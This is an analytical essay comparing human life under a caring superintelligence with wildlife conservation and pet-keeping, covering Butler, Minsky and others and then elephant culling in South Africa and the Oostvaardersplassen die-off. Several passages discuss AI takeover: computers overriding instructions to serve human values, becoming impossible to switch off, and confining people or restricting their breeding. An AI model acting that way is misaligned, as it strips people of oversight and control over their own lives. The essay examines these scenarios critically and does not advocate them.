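# Wildlife conservation and pet-keeping as analogies for human life under a caring superintelligence

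## The comparison and its history

For more than 160 years, writers on intelligent machines have compared the future of people with the present life of animals in human care. In some versions people become pets, fed and sheltered in a household they do not run. In others they become something like working horses or the wildlife in a national park, where the park authority protects the animals' survival but also limits their numbers and movements. These comparisons all raise the question of whether an AI far stronger than people, if it cared about them, would treat them as people treat protected wildlife or pets.

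The question is more troubling because people interfere with the animals they care about. Conservationists fence wild herds and have sometimes shot part of a herd to protect its habitat. Zoos keep animals in enclosures for life. Owners who would sit up all night with a sick cat also have it neutered. Most of these people sincerely care about the animals. Much of the writing on dangerous AI concerns machines that are hostile or indifferent to people, but the comparison with animals is most useful for thinking about machines that care about people.

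### Terms

*Caring control* means restricting a weaker being's movement, breeding or choices while sincerely valuing its survival or welfare. The term excludes both a farmer who fences hens purely for their eggs and a birdwatcher who puts out seed but doesn't restrict the birds. The *keeper* is the stronger party, which can be a park authority, a zoo, a pet owner or, in the comparison, a *superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain.

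Keepers differ in what they are trying to protect. This *unit of care* may be the individual animal, the population, the species or the ecosystem. A woman who pays for an operation on her old dog cares about that dog. A ranger who shoots forty deer so that the rest can survive the winter cares about the herd, and the forty gain nothing. People would therefore learn little from hearing that a superintelligence "cares about humanity" unless they also knew whether it valued each person or only the continued existence of people.

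The terms wild, captive and domesticated also need defining. A wild animal belongs to a population that people have not bred, and it finds its own food and mates, though it may do so inside a very large fence. A captive animal lives in an enclosure and gets its food from people. Captivity is a condition of the individual that can begin in an afternoon, and release can sometimes end it. A zoo tiger is captive without being domesticated, because domestication is genetic change in a population over generations of living with humans and being bred by them. Releasing an animal does not reverse that change, so a stray dog is still domesticated even though it is not captive.

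Writers on AI tend to conflate captivity with domestication. People would be captive as soon as an AI moved them into a comfortable enclosure, but they would become domesticated only if it influenced, over generations, who had children with whom.

### Butler's domesticated humans

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made the first well-known statement of the comparison. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, he published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. People keep and improve the useful machines, which plays the role that natural selection plays for living things. They also keep adding to the machines' power to regulate themselves, which Butler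 expected to become for machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicted that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race.

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler writes that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expects people to go on existing and even improve, and to be "probably better off" domesticated than in their present wild state. The 1935 reprint has "constantly" instead of "probably", which makes the claim much stronger.

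Butler gives a reason for the optimism, which few later writers do. He says that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly, and that they depend on these animals. Machines would depend on people just as heavily, since they would need people to build, fuel and repair them and to make new machines from the remains of dead ones. To support the parallel, Butler imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies and a catastrophe cuts off all foreign trade. The loss of human life would be fearful, he says, and if mankind died out, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse".

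Butler also noted that this reason would apply only while machines depended on people, "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", that is, until machines could make machines without human help. He thought that day was very remote, but conceded that machinery was already helping to produce machinery and that people would be glad to push the process further.

The argument has a weakness even before that day comes. Need explains why a keeper preserves a stock of useful animals, but not why the keeper would treat any one of them well. Butler claims that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of the lower animals than it has taken away. This can just about be defended for the herd as a whole, since farmers breed many sheep that would otherwise never have lived, but it is hard to defend for a single sheep on its way to slaughter. (Butler does add that machines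 cannot eat people.) Care based on need can also end when the need does. Owners kept many horses while they needed them to pull things, and far fewer once engines did the pulling. Most of the horses that remain have owners who like horses, and Butler's letter does not suggest that machines would keep people for that reason.

Butler may not have meant to reassure his readers. The letter is half a joke, and it ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler says, that only proves that the servitude has already begun.

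Nine years later he reworked the letter into the chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) called "The Book of the Machines". The prediction that people will be better off domesticated is no longer his own there. He attributes it to the many who "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". They still argue from dependence, but more harshly, saying that the machines will rule with a rod of iron but will not eat us. Butler objects that people would come to rank no higher beside the machines than the beasts of the field rank beside people. He does not deny that the machines would be kind, but he thinks it shameful to accept such a position, however well people are treated.

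*Erewhon* also describes the reverse dependence, of people on machines. The human population has grown because of steam power, so suddenly withdrawing it would cause a general breakdown. On this account, people must choose between a good deal of suffering now and gradual displacement later.

### Pets and dogs, 1970 to 2015

The best-known version with pets is by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brad Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature in the 20 November issue of *Life* about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

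People usually quote the remark alone, but it reads differently in context. Minsky had told Darrach that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would educate itself to genius level within months. (Other researchers told Darrach it might take 15 years.) Darrach reports that governments and companies would gradually hand economic and military decisions to computers. A programmer could instruct such a computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous computer could presumably write a program that overrode the instruction, without any malice. Darrach asked why nobody would just unplug it. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs an economy or defends a country is like cutting off the country's food supply, and that it would leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians.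 He then said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

So Minsky considers being kept as pets a fortunate outcome of a disaster. He gives no reason why the computers would want pets, and his use of "lucky" suggests that he has none. Unlike Butler, who wrote in his letter that people would be safe because machines would need them, Minsky thought people would be stuck because they would need the machines.

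The wording of Minsky's remark depends on Darrach's reporting, which was not careful. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald", spells the robot's name "Shaky" where its makers wrote Shakey, and says he got gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was thinking the same thing he was. American Heritage (2001) gives a second quotation, from around 1967, in which Minsky says that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". If genuine, it is gloomier than the line in Life, which allowed that people might be kept as pets if they were lucky. Both versions treat being a pet as about the best that people could hope for.

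Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison in an interview when asked about friendship with robots. *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) prints the interview, and Omni magazine had published a slightly different version in August 1987. Liversidge asked whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people, and whether Shannon could imagine being friends with one. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do and could visualise a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

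In that exchange the dog stands for a companion who is also the lesser party. Shannon doesn't mention leads, training or breeding, or who decides. Earlier in the interview, while discussing chess computers, he said he was "rooting for machines" and had always been on their side. His wife Betty remarked that this made some people very angry. Shannon added that he did not know whether machines would replace people. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a 1989 visit to the Shannons, reports that he thought machines could think but doubted that they "would take over".

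Days after Shannon's death, Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, forwarded a newsgroup post that combined the two answers Shannon had given Liversidge. In the combined version, Shannon seemed to predict that people would become the robots' dogs and to cheer for that outcome, which is a much stranger opinion than either of the original answers. More recently, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* labelled the dogs remark a warning about superintelligent AI in its headline, but explained in the article that Shannon was describing companionship, mutual love and loyalty. The comparison allows both readings because owners love their dogs and also control them.

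In 2015 two technology entrepreneurs brought the comparison to a larger public. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, wondered in a newspaper interview whether people would end up as the machines' family pets. By that summer, according to press reports, he was cheerful about the prospect, describing it as a life in which someone always looks after you. He argued that machines that clever would know they had to keep nature, and that people are part of nature. That is closer to a reason for protecting wildlife than for keeping a pet. Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky. This repeats Minsky's remark, including the condition, and like Minsky, Musk gave no reason why the machines would keep people as pets.

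### Three uses of one comparison

These statements use the same image for different purposes. One is to reassure people that, since dogs mostly have good lives with humans, humans could have good lives with machines. Butler's letter, taken at face value, makes this argument, and so do Wozniak's later statements. Anyone who uses the comparison this way needs to explain why the keeper is kind and why the kindness would last. The choice of animal also matters. Dogs in affectionate homes make the future look pleasant, but caged hens, which are just as much under human control, do not.

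The comparison also serves as a warning, which expresses two different fears. Minsky fears that the luck may run out, and that people who live only because someone tolerates them may die when that tolerance ends. In *Erewhon*, Butler objects to the lower rank itself, even if the luck lasts forever. Political philosophers in the republican tradition have a related idea, *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. Making an AI reliably kind would address much of Minsky's worry but little of Butler's.

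The most modest use of the analogy is to show that care and control can exist together. An owner who has a cat neutered restricts it about as deeply as one can restrict an animal, yet may love it dearly. Even though the owner is human, this one case refutes the general principle that care always excludes control. A superintelligence that confined people or limited how many children they had would therefore not prove by doing so that it didn't care about them. The example shows that a caring AI could behave like a cat owner, but not how likely that is.

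### What the analogy needs

To get from "could" to "would" one needs an argument from analogy. Such arguments start from the fact that two cases are alike in some respects, note that the first has a further feature, and conclude that the second probably has it too. Piling up resemblances does not do much for them. What helps is a cause: something that produces the treatment in the animal case and would also be at work between an AI and people. Take some practice P, such as fencing, and some cause C. The argument then has this form:

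1. Keepers of animals do P because of C.
2. C would also hold between a superintelligence and the people it cared about.
3. Nothing else in the AI case would stop C from leading to P.

If all three hold, one should expect P from the AI. Each can fail separately, and the third is the easiest to forget.

A dog on a lead beside a busy road is an example of a shared cause. The owner restrains the dog because they care about it and can foresee what a car would do to it, which the dog cannot. A superintelligence that cared about people would presumably also foresee dangers they missed, so it would have the same motive to restrain them. Whether it would do so is a question for the third step, since an AI could explain the danger to a person in words, which an owner cannot do with a dog.

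The comparison people most often make is that a superintelligence would be more intelligent than people, as people are more intelligent than dogs. That gap helps explain why people have power over dogs, but it can't explain why they care for them, since people are also more intelligent than rats and poison them. People care for dogs because they like them, after thousands of years of breeding dogs that people like. Anyone who expects a dog's life under a superintelligence has to explain what would take the place of that liking.

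Butler's letter does better on this test than the remarks of Minsky, Shannon or Musk. Butler attributes the keeper's kindness to a need for the animal's services, and argues that machines would need people in the same way until they could build, fuel and repair themselves. A superintelligence, as defined above, could do most of that work, so Butler's reason for expecting kindness is weakest in the case where people would most want it. If a superintelligence did keep people in comfort, the cause would more likely resemble whatever moves people to protect animals they have no use for.

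## Elephants in Kruger National Park: fences, culling and contraception

Kruger National Park covers about 19,500 square kilometres of savanna on South Africa's border with Mozambique. Its staff have guarded elephants against poachers and drilled boreholes to give wildlife water in dry years. Between 1967 and 1994 they also shot about 14,500 elephants, because they feared that a growing herd would destroy the park's woodland and, with it, other species they were supposed to protect.

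### Why the herd grew

Hunters had killed nearly all of South Africa's elephants by the 1890s, and Kruger's first warden found none in the park in 1903. Ian Whyte, for many years the park's elephant specialist, writes in *Headaches and Heartaches* (2001) that by 1905 the warden's staff had found signs of elephants near the middle of the park. The animals spread from there, reaching the northern end in 1945 and the southern end in 1958.

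Most South African elephant herds are fenced in, so they can't leave when food runs short, as elephants in open country can. *NDF Assessment for Loxodonta africana (African savanna elephant)* (2026), an official judgement by the South African National Biodiversity Institute (SANBI) on whether trade harms the species, reports that elephants have less than 2.8% of the country's land and that the law requires anyone who keeps them to fence them adequately. The fences keep elephants out of people's crops, which also saves elephants from being shot, but they stop young bulls from dispersing.

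Artificial water mattered as much. *Eco-epidemiological and pathological features of wildlife mortality events related to cyanobacterial bio-intoxication*, a study of animals poisoned at two Kruger dams, describes how managers in the 1960s and 1970s sank boreholes and dammed rivers after severe droughts. Farms, factories and forestry upstream had also been drawing down the park's main rivers. Zungu and Slotow (2022), in *A systematic review of the success and unintended consequences of management interventions*, explain that artificial water protects elephants from droughts that would otherwise limit their numbers, so the population grows. It also lets them feed in areas that were once too dry for them, which gives the trees there less time to recover.

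### The ceiling and the culls

For decades rangers could only guess at the number of elephants in Kruger. In 1964 they put it at 2,374. Three years later the first full aerial census counted 6,586. Most of the increase must have come from better counting, because elephants carry a calf for 22 months and cannot breed fast enough to nearly triple their population in three years. But managers were already worried about damage to vegetation, and they decided to hold the population at around 7,000.

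Whyte explains the figure of 7,000. Biologists elsewhere in Africa were arriving at similar densities, and one had recommended one elephant per square mile for Tsavo in Kenya, though nobody carried out the recommendation. Kruger covers roughly 8,000 square miles, so 7,000 elephants was just below that density. It was also close to the number the managers had just counted.

To hold a population steady, managers must remove each year as many animals as it would otherwise gain. A herd of size N growing at a yearly rate r gains r × N. For 7,000 elephants:

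- at 6% growth, 0.06 × 7,000 = 420 a year
- at 7% growth, 0.07 × 7,000 = 490 a year

The real total was slightly higher. National Geographic's *Desperate measure* (2008) gives 14,562 elephants killed over 28 years, or 520 a year. A herd somewhat above the ceiling, or growing a little faster, would explain the difference.

Culling has to be repeated because each cull removes only one year's growth and the herd then grows again. By the time culling ended, Kruger's staff had killed twice as many elephants as the park held at any one time. Culling may even keep growth high. Zungu and Slotow report that it leaves a young population with plenty to eat, which breeds quickly once the shooting stops.

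Each August and September, a helicopter crew spent 18 days following the park's watercourses and counting the elephants. A committee considered the count, and then the culling teams went out. Female elephants stay with their mothers for life, so managers thought it cruel to break up families and preferred to kill each family together. The teams usually shot the matriarch, the family's oldest female and leader, first, then the others, with the youngest last. Whyte, who was present at many of these operations, told National Geographic that he could stay sane only by closing his mind to what he saw.

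### The orphans of Pilanesberg

The teams spared some of the young elephants, which seemed the kinder choice, and sent them to new reserves that had none. One of these reserves was Pilanesberg, a 560-square-kilometre park north-west of Johannesburg, which got most of its elephants from Kruger, starting in 1981.

According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, rangers there found 20 dead white rhinos in 1994, most of them killed within two months, and elephants killed another 20 two years later. The wounds matched elephant tusks, and in 1997 someone saw a young bull elephant killing a rhino.

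The young bulls had come into musth, a state of high testosterone and aggression, about ten years early. The presence of older bulls normally suppresses musth in younger ones, but Pilanesberg had no older bulls, because the culls had killed them or left them behind in Kruger. In 1998 managers brought in six full-grown males, and the killings by young bulls stopped. Rob Slotow and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2000. They found that the young males spent less time in musth after the older bulls arrived, according to Science News' *Really big guys restrain youth violence*.

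This before-and-after comparison covered only one park, and the deaths had come in bursts, so a quiet spell after 1998 would prove little by itself. Evidence from a second park makes coincidence much less likely. *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* describes the same problem with orphans from Kruger's culls. Managers there added ten older bulls in May 2000, and elephants killed only two rhinos between September 2000 and October 2001.

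Orphans could also have trouble with other elephants. *Identifying the Effects of Social Disruption through Translocation on African Elephants* describes five unrelated young elephants whose families were killed in Kruger's 1992 cull. They entered Pongola Game Reserve in 2000 and tried to join the herd there, but it would not accept them.

### What the survivors did not learn

Shannon, Slotow and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling*, tested how well Pilanesberg's elephants understood one another. They compared its 200 or so elephants, in 16 families, with about 1,500 in 58 families in Amboseli, a Kenyan park that people have disturbed relatively little. Between 2007 and 2010 they parked a vehicle 100 metres from relaxed families and played the call of an adult female through loudspeakers. They filmed the families to see whether they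 bunched together defensively, and whether the adult females kept listening or sniffed for the caller.

In one experiment, the team played families the call of a familiar elephant, a less familiar one from the same park, or a stranger from the other park. They made 84 playbacks to 39 families in Amboseli and 57 to 14 families in Pilanesberg. Amboseli's elephants bunched together more often for strangers than for familiar callers (p = 0.01), but Pilanesberg's showed no reliable difference (p = 0.50), perhaps only because orphans who grew up among strangers had become more tolerant of them.

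The other experiment dealt with this possibility. Older females are generally dominant, and any elephant gains by knowing when a dominant stranger is near. The team altered recorded calls so that the same caller sounded 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 years old, and played them 81 times to 32 families in Amboseli and 52 times to 13 families in Pilanesberg. In Amboseli, families were more likely to bunch together when the caller sounded older (p < 0.001). If the estimate is read in the usual way for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of bunching nearly doubled with every ten years of the caller's apparent age. In Pilanesberg, the effect of apparent age was almost exactly zero. The difference between the parks was also significant (p = 0.02).

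Pilanesberg's elephants bunched together defensively about as much overall as Amboseli's, but regardless of who was calling. Shannon and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the shock of the culls or growing up without elders to learn from. They also had only one park of each kind, and the two differ in more than their history. For instance, Pilanesberg's oldest matriarch was 47 and Amboseli's was 70, though the result held when the team left out Amboseli's matriarchs over 47. The later *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* repeated the comparison using the roars of one lion or three, and the disrupted population was again worse at judging the danger.

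Kruger's managers had measured their success by the size of the herd, and by that measure the orphans were doing well, because they survived and bred. The damage was to relationships between elephants, which a census doesn't record.

### Elephants or woodland

Whyte put the managers' case to a meeting of British parliamentarians and scientists, and Science in Parliament (2007) printed it. He said that at low and moderate densities, elephants help other species by spreading seeds, opening up thickets and digging for water in dry riverbeds, but at high densities they turn woodland into grassland, which harms the species that need woodland. Managers therefore had to choose whether to run a park for its elephants or for all its species, and Whyte saw no way to have both unlimited elephants and full biodiversity.

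This is a dispute about what the first section called the unit of care. Opponents of culling cared about the individual elephant, which has a family and, many of them thought, some awareness of death. Kruger's managers cared about the ecosystem and were willing to kill healthy elephants to protect it. The elephants' interests also conflict with those of vultures that need tall trees to nest in.

There is good evidence that elephants can change a place drastically. Zungu and Slotow cite studies of Venetia-Limpopo, a South African reserve where elephants accounted for more than 63% of tree loss after their reintroduction and eliminated one population of trees. But this evidence did not show that Kruger needed a ceiling of 7,000 elephants. In 2006 the government convened a round table of scientists, including Whyte. Keith Lindsay, another member, reported in Science in Parliament that they had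 reached full consensus that there was no compelling case for a large and immediate reduction. They also found no scientific basis for the 7,000 figure. Kruger's big trees had kept declining through the decades of culling.

Lindsay also criticized managers for using the woodland of the early 1900s as their baseline, because ivory hunters had already removed the elephants by then. Whyte's answer is that elephants may have been scarce in Kruger long before hunters brought guns. Only one of the park's 109 rock shelters with San paintings shows elephants, and more than half of the baobabs in the far north show no elephant damage, even though such scars last for centuries. This evidence is suggestive, but Whyte admits that nobody knows how many elephants there were.

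Rudi van Aarde, an ecologist at the University of Pretoria, thought the managers had mistaken the cause of the trouble, which he attributed to fences and artificial water that keep elephants on the same ground all year. In 2007 he and Tim Jackson proposed that southern African countries link their reserves into much larger ones. Elephants could then leave crowded areas for emptier ones, arrivals in one place would offset deaths in another, and vegetation would have time to recover. Closing boreholes would let dry seasons limit elephant numbers again. SANBI leans towards this view of the damage. It finds little consistent evidence linking ecological change to elephant density, and suggests that how intensively elephants use a landscape may matter more.

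Whyte thought linking reserves was unrealistic. The new Limpopo National Park, just across the border in Mozambique, still had about 22,000 people living in it, and the Mozambican government did not want more elephants among them. But elephants now move between Kruger, the private reserves to its west and Mozambique, and they meet more people. SANBI counts about 452 elephants killed in South Africa between 2010 and 2020 for causing damage or threatening people, mainly around Kruger and along the Limpopo River. On a smaller scale, *Fence Removal Enhances Elephant Movement and Promotes Behavioural, Physiological and Ecological Functioning* reports benefits at Kariega, a private reserve that removed an internal fence at the start of 2024, letting two separate herds share the land.

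Elephants also die under van Aarde's approach. If food and water are to limit a herd, some elephants must go hungry, and calves will be among the first to die. Lindsay wrote that the round table wanted to encourage these deaths. So both sides of the scientific dispute accepted that elephants would die to keep the herd in check, but disagreed about whether they should be shot or left to die in droughts.

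### Preventing births

Contraception offered a way to limit a herd without killing elephants. In the first attempt in Kruger, vets gave ten cows oestrogen, which prevented pregnancy but kept them in heat for a year. Bulls pursued them, families broke up, and Whyte reports that many more small calves died.

The method now in use is a vaccine called pZP, which Kruger first tried in the mid-1990s. Its active ingredient is proteins from the zona pellucida, the coat around an egg cell, taken from the ovaries of slaughtered pigs. An elephant cow injected with the vaccine makes antibodies against those proteins. The antibodies attach to the similar coat around her own eggs, so sperm cannot bind to them. Her hormones keep working, and the vaccine does no apparent harm if she is already pregnant.

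A team can deliver the contraceptive by dart from a helicopter and treat a small population in half an hour. In the Greater Makalali reserve, treated cows had no calves, and an 11-year study there found no lasting change in social behaviour or in how the elephants used the reserve. In larger populations, the contraceptive has prevented over 95% of pregnancies. Zungu and Slotow counted 811 cows under treatment in 27 reserves in 2017, an average of about 30 per reserve.

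Contraception would be a much larger task in Kruger. Whyte calculated that stabilising an elephant population means treating 75% of its breeding females, or about 40% of all its elephants. In Kruger in 2007, that meant 5,000 cows. Each would have needed an initial injection and two boosters at three-week intervals, a total of 15,000 dartings in the first round, followed by regular boosters for as long as the programme lasted. At Kruger's present numbers, about 12,000 cows would need treatment.

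The vaccine is also slow to shrink a herd that is already too large, because it only stops births and elephants can live for about 60 years. It kills no elephants, but it does restrict them. A treated cow has no calves and comes into heat again about every 15 weeks. Young females normally learn by looking after calves, which they can't do in a family that has had no births for ten years. Zungu and Slotow recommend allowing some births. Nobody yet knows whether the effect wears off in a cow treated for more than a decade.

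### After the culls

Kruger stopped culling elephants in 1994 because of public pressure and doubts about the science, and a moratorium followed in 1995. In 2008 the government issued national Norms and Standards for managing elephants. Managers may cull only after they have considered and rejected the other options, and only with official approval of a culling plan. They may not cull merely to change where elephants spend their time. SANBI reports that no culls have taken place under these rules, though it lists elephants shot for other reasons, such as trophies.

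Kruger had about 8,000 elephants when culling stopped, and more than 13,000 by 2008. SANBI's figure for 2024 is 30,176. Part of the increase comes from a new survey method, which suggests that the older counts missed about 15% of the animals.

These numbers partly support both camps. The herd is more than four times the old ceiling, as the managers warned it would be, but its growth has slowed, as van Aarde expected. SANBI gives yearly growth of 6.1% in the mid-1990s and 3.5% between 2006 and 2013, and considers the population now roughly stable. Interviewed in *Natural ruses rule out culling for elephants* (O'Hara, 2014), Sam Ferreira, an ecologist with the national parks agency, gave a steeper fall, from 6.5% to 2%, and credited the park's new policy of imitating natural processes. The slowdown is hard to interpret because elephants also walk into Kruger from elsewhere, and a census can't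 separate arrivals from births.

The debate has since shifted to smaller reserves. Espley reports in Africa Geographic that private reserves on Kruger's western edge intend to include culling in their management plan. Africa Geographic has called for more openness about the science behind the proposal.

### Madikwe

The sharpest dispute in 2025 and 2026 has been over Madikwe, a fenced reserve in North West province with one of South Africa's largest elephant populations. The South African National Biodiversity Institute puts the population at 1,629. In May 2026 members of parliament heard that it could approach 1,900 by the end of the year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Elephant culling 'last resort' as MPs warn of crisis in reserves* (2026). Elephants starved in the reserve's last drought, and the NSPCA, the country's statutory animal welfare body, condemned what happened. The chair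 of the parliamentary committee warned that the herd was "a single drought away" from a much deeper crisis.

The minister approved a management plan for Madikwe in 2023. Pinnock (2026) notes in *Madikwe reserve and the normalisation of killing elephants* that the plan favours contraception and moving families elsewhere, and allows culling only where those have failed. Few reserves have room for more elephants, so in practice contraception was the main hope. The opinion piece *Culling elephants is a last resort* (Daily Maverick, 2026) blames the provincial authorities for failing to carry out contraception planned since 2020, and claims this would have brought breeding under control by 2026. The province now wants to remove 1,000 elephants over five years.

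Andrew de Blocq, a Democratic Alliance MP, conceded in parliament that Madikwe might need a cull. Daily Maverick's *Elephants* (2026) reports his complaint that official delay may be making one look unavoidable. The provincial task team had not produced the final report due in November 2025 and had not met at all in 2026. The deputy minister replied that culling remained a last resort and needed ministerial approval.

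The restoration ecologist Robert Kröger thinks the delay no longer matters to the decision. In *Why inaction on elephant overpopulation may cause greater animal suffering* (2026), he argues that the only options left are culling and doing nothing, and that doing nothing means starvation. Because people built the fence, they bear some responsibility for a famine inside it, a problem that Dutch managers also faced with starving cattle, horses and deer at Oostvaardersplassen. But Kröger expects a die-off to kill between a few dozen and a few hundred elephants, while the province's plan would remove 1,000. On these figures a cull would kill more elephants, so his argument has to rest on how they die.

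A quick death is better than starvation, which is a strong reason to prefer culling to drought. The survivors' welfare also matters, but drought can harm them too. *Knowledge transmission, culture and the consequences of social disruption in wild elephants*, a 2025 review, finds the most profound social changes after poaching, culling or severe drought. Pinnock, in the article that Kröger was answering, had pointed out that the rains had returned and that some deaths in a drought are normal. The immediate emergency is therefore over, but the herd will be larger when the next drought comes.

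The arithmetic from Kruger also applies to Madikwe. If the reserve started with a population of 1,900 elephants growing at 7% a year, and managers removed 200 every year, it would still have about 1,500 after five years, and they would be adding more than 100 a year. Unless managers also prevented births, they would have to keep killing or moving elephants indefinitely.

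## Oostvaardersplassen: a fenced reserve left without management

Kruger's managers decided how many elephants the park should hold and shot the surplus. The Oostvaardersplassen is a fenced Dutch reserve of about 5,500 hectares between the cities of Almere and Lelystad. For some twenty years, its managers, by contrast, set no limit on the number of cattle, horses and red deer, and let food and weather determine how many survived. In the winter of 2017 to 2018, 3,226 of about 5,230 animals died. Rangers shot nearly nine in ten of the animals that died, because they expected them to die anyway.

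### A wilderness made by people

The land was sea floor until 1968, when the Dutch drained the South Flevoland polder. They had intended this part for industry, but nobody built there and it became a marsh. Greylag geese moved in and ate the reeds, which kept them from covering the marsh, but the geese also needed short grass. According to ICMO2's *Natural processes, animal welfare, moral aspects and management of the Oostvaardersplassen* (2010), a report by an international commission advising the Dutch government, managers brought in grazing animals to keep the grass short. Heck cattle came in 1983, konik horses in 1984 and red deer in 1992. Two German zoo directors bred Heck cattle to resemble the aurochs, the extinct wild ancestor of cattle. Koniks are small, hardy horses from Poland.

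The idea of using cattle and horses in this way came from the Dutch ecologist Frans Vera. He thought that aurochs, wild horses and other large grazers had kept much of prehistoric lowland Europe as a mixture of pasture and woodland, whereas most ecologists pictured it as unbroken forest. If he was right, a reserve with enough large grazers would need no mowing or felling, and people could leave it unmanaged.

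In 1996 Staatsbosbeheer, the state forestry service, took over the reserve, and the agriculture minister classified the herds as wild animals, which weakened the legal case for looking after each animal. J.H.M. Linthorst, a critic of the policy, told a meeting recorded in Provincie Flevoland's *Verslag Oostvaardersplassenbijeenkomst van 7 mei 2014* (2014) that the grazers were originally a means of managing the reserve but had become a goal in themselves since 1996.

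### How hunger came to limit the herds

ICMO2 classified the reserve's processes as natural or man-made. It counted the food supply's limit on the herds as natural. It counted predation and movement to other areas, which can also limit a herd, as man-made because people controlled both. The fence stopped the animals from leaving, and nothing in the reserve hunted them.

Ecologists often describe a population that runs short of food with the logistic equation:

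yearly growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N and r are the herd's size and growth rate, as in the Kruger calculation, except that r here assumes unlimited food. K is the carrying capacity, the number of animals the land can support. When the herd is small, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is about r × N, as in Kruger. When N reaches K, growth stops because as many animals die as are born. ICMO2 estimated that the reserve could support about 3,500 animals over a year old. In November 2010 it held 3,375.

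The equation treats the carrying capacity, K, as fixed, but the reserve could feed many more animals in summer than in winter. Deer and horses on unfenced land can move to better winter ground. Those in the reserve had 1,714 hectares of grassland that they could use all year, with little shelter. After several mild winters, the herd could be much larger than a hard winter would support, so many animals died at once when a hard winter came.

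The grazing did not produce Vera's mixture of pasture and woodland either. Commissie Van Geel's *Advies Beheer Oostvaardersplassen* (2018), written for the province of Flevoland, describes how the herds turned scrub and tall vegetation into open, short grass. This counts against expecting Vera's mixture inside a fence, but it is only weak evidence against his view of prehistoric Europe, where herds could move on and wolves hunted them.

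### Shooting weak animals early

After many animals died in the winter of 2005, the government appointed a first international committee. ICMO's *Reconciling Nature and Human Interests* (2006) concluded that doing nothing would not meet acceptable welfare standards. Shooting animals in autumn to keep the herd small would work, but it would kill many healthy ones, which the committee believed the public would dislike. The committee recommended *reactive culling*, in which rangers watch the herds every day in late winter and shoot animals that are unlikely to survive. The target was to shoot 90% of these animals while they could still stand.

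ICMO expected up to half the animals to die in some years. It pointed to two Scottish islands where grazing animals also live without predators. More than half the Soay sheep on St Kilda die in about one year in five, and more than half the red deer on Rum in about one year in six.

After starving animals appeared on television in the hard winter of 2010, the government set up a new commission, ICMO2. It found that rangers had shot only 75 to 80% of the dying animals in time during the worst periods. It wanted them to start earlier, from 15 December, and to consider an animal's surroundings as well as its body condition. Rangers would spare a very thin deer in mild weather with grass to eat, but shoot an equally thin one in a long frost with little food. They would spare a deer in good condition even in the frost. Early shooting saves animals weeks of hunger, but rangers will also shoot some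 that would have recovered, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones.

According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the Christian Democrat Ormel said in the debate on ICMO2's findings that the state secretary had made clear the experiment was over. In practice, the herds still had no size limit. Van Geel's committee later found that managers had followed only part of ICMO2's advice, and that its culling rule had helped the herds grow strongly after mild winters.

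### The winter of 2017 to 2018

Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers (2018), in *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen*, give the official figures for 1 December to 30 April:

| | Alive on 1 December | Died by 30 April | Share of herd that died | Share of deaths by shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% | 89% |
| Konik horses | 1,050 | 467 | 44% | 90% |
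| Heck cattle | 230 | 75 | 33% | 88% |
| Total | 5,230 | 3,226 | 62% | 89% |

Rangers shot about 2,870 animals, and about 350 others died without being shot. Subtracting these deaths from the starting population leaves about 2,000 survivors. Poor condition accounted for 96% of the deaths. The winter was slightly warmer than normal overall, but a cold spell came in February and March, when animals have little fat left.

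Hunger alone might have killed more or fewer than 62% of the animals. Some of those that rangers shot might have lived, and each death left more grass for the others. Still, deer and horses died at a higher rate than in any winter since 2005, and the overall rate was well above the 50% that ICMO had told the government to expect in bad years.

The province and Staatsbosbeheer agreed to emergency feeding, and hundreds of people demonstrated at the edge of the reserve (DutchNews.nl, 2018). Ecologists and rangers received death threats, according to a press report reposted by Focusing on Wildlife, and protesters compared the reserve to Auschwitz.

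From 1 March to 3 May staff put out 600 tonnes of hay, although both international committees had advised against feeding. ICMO2 had explained that starving animals often cannot recover even if they eat, and that rich food can kill a deer or cow whose gut has adapted to coarse winter plants. Feeding from early winter would avoid this, but more animals would survive to breed, and the larger herd would run short of food again. Most of the dead were deer, which used the hay less than the cattle and horses did.

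### A ceiling after all

Flevoland had appointed Pieter van Geel's committee in November 2017, before most of these deaths. The committee wrote that one could see the die-off as a correction by nature, but that the Dutch public would not broadly accept it. People lived close by and could see animals growing thin in what the committee called an incomplete, fenced system.

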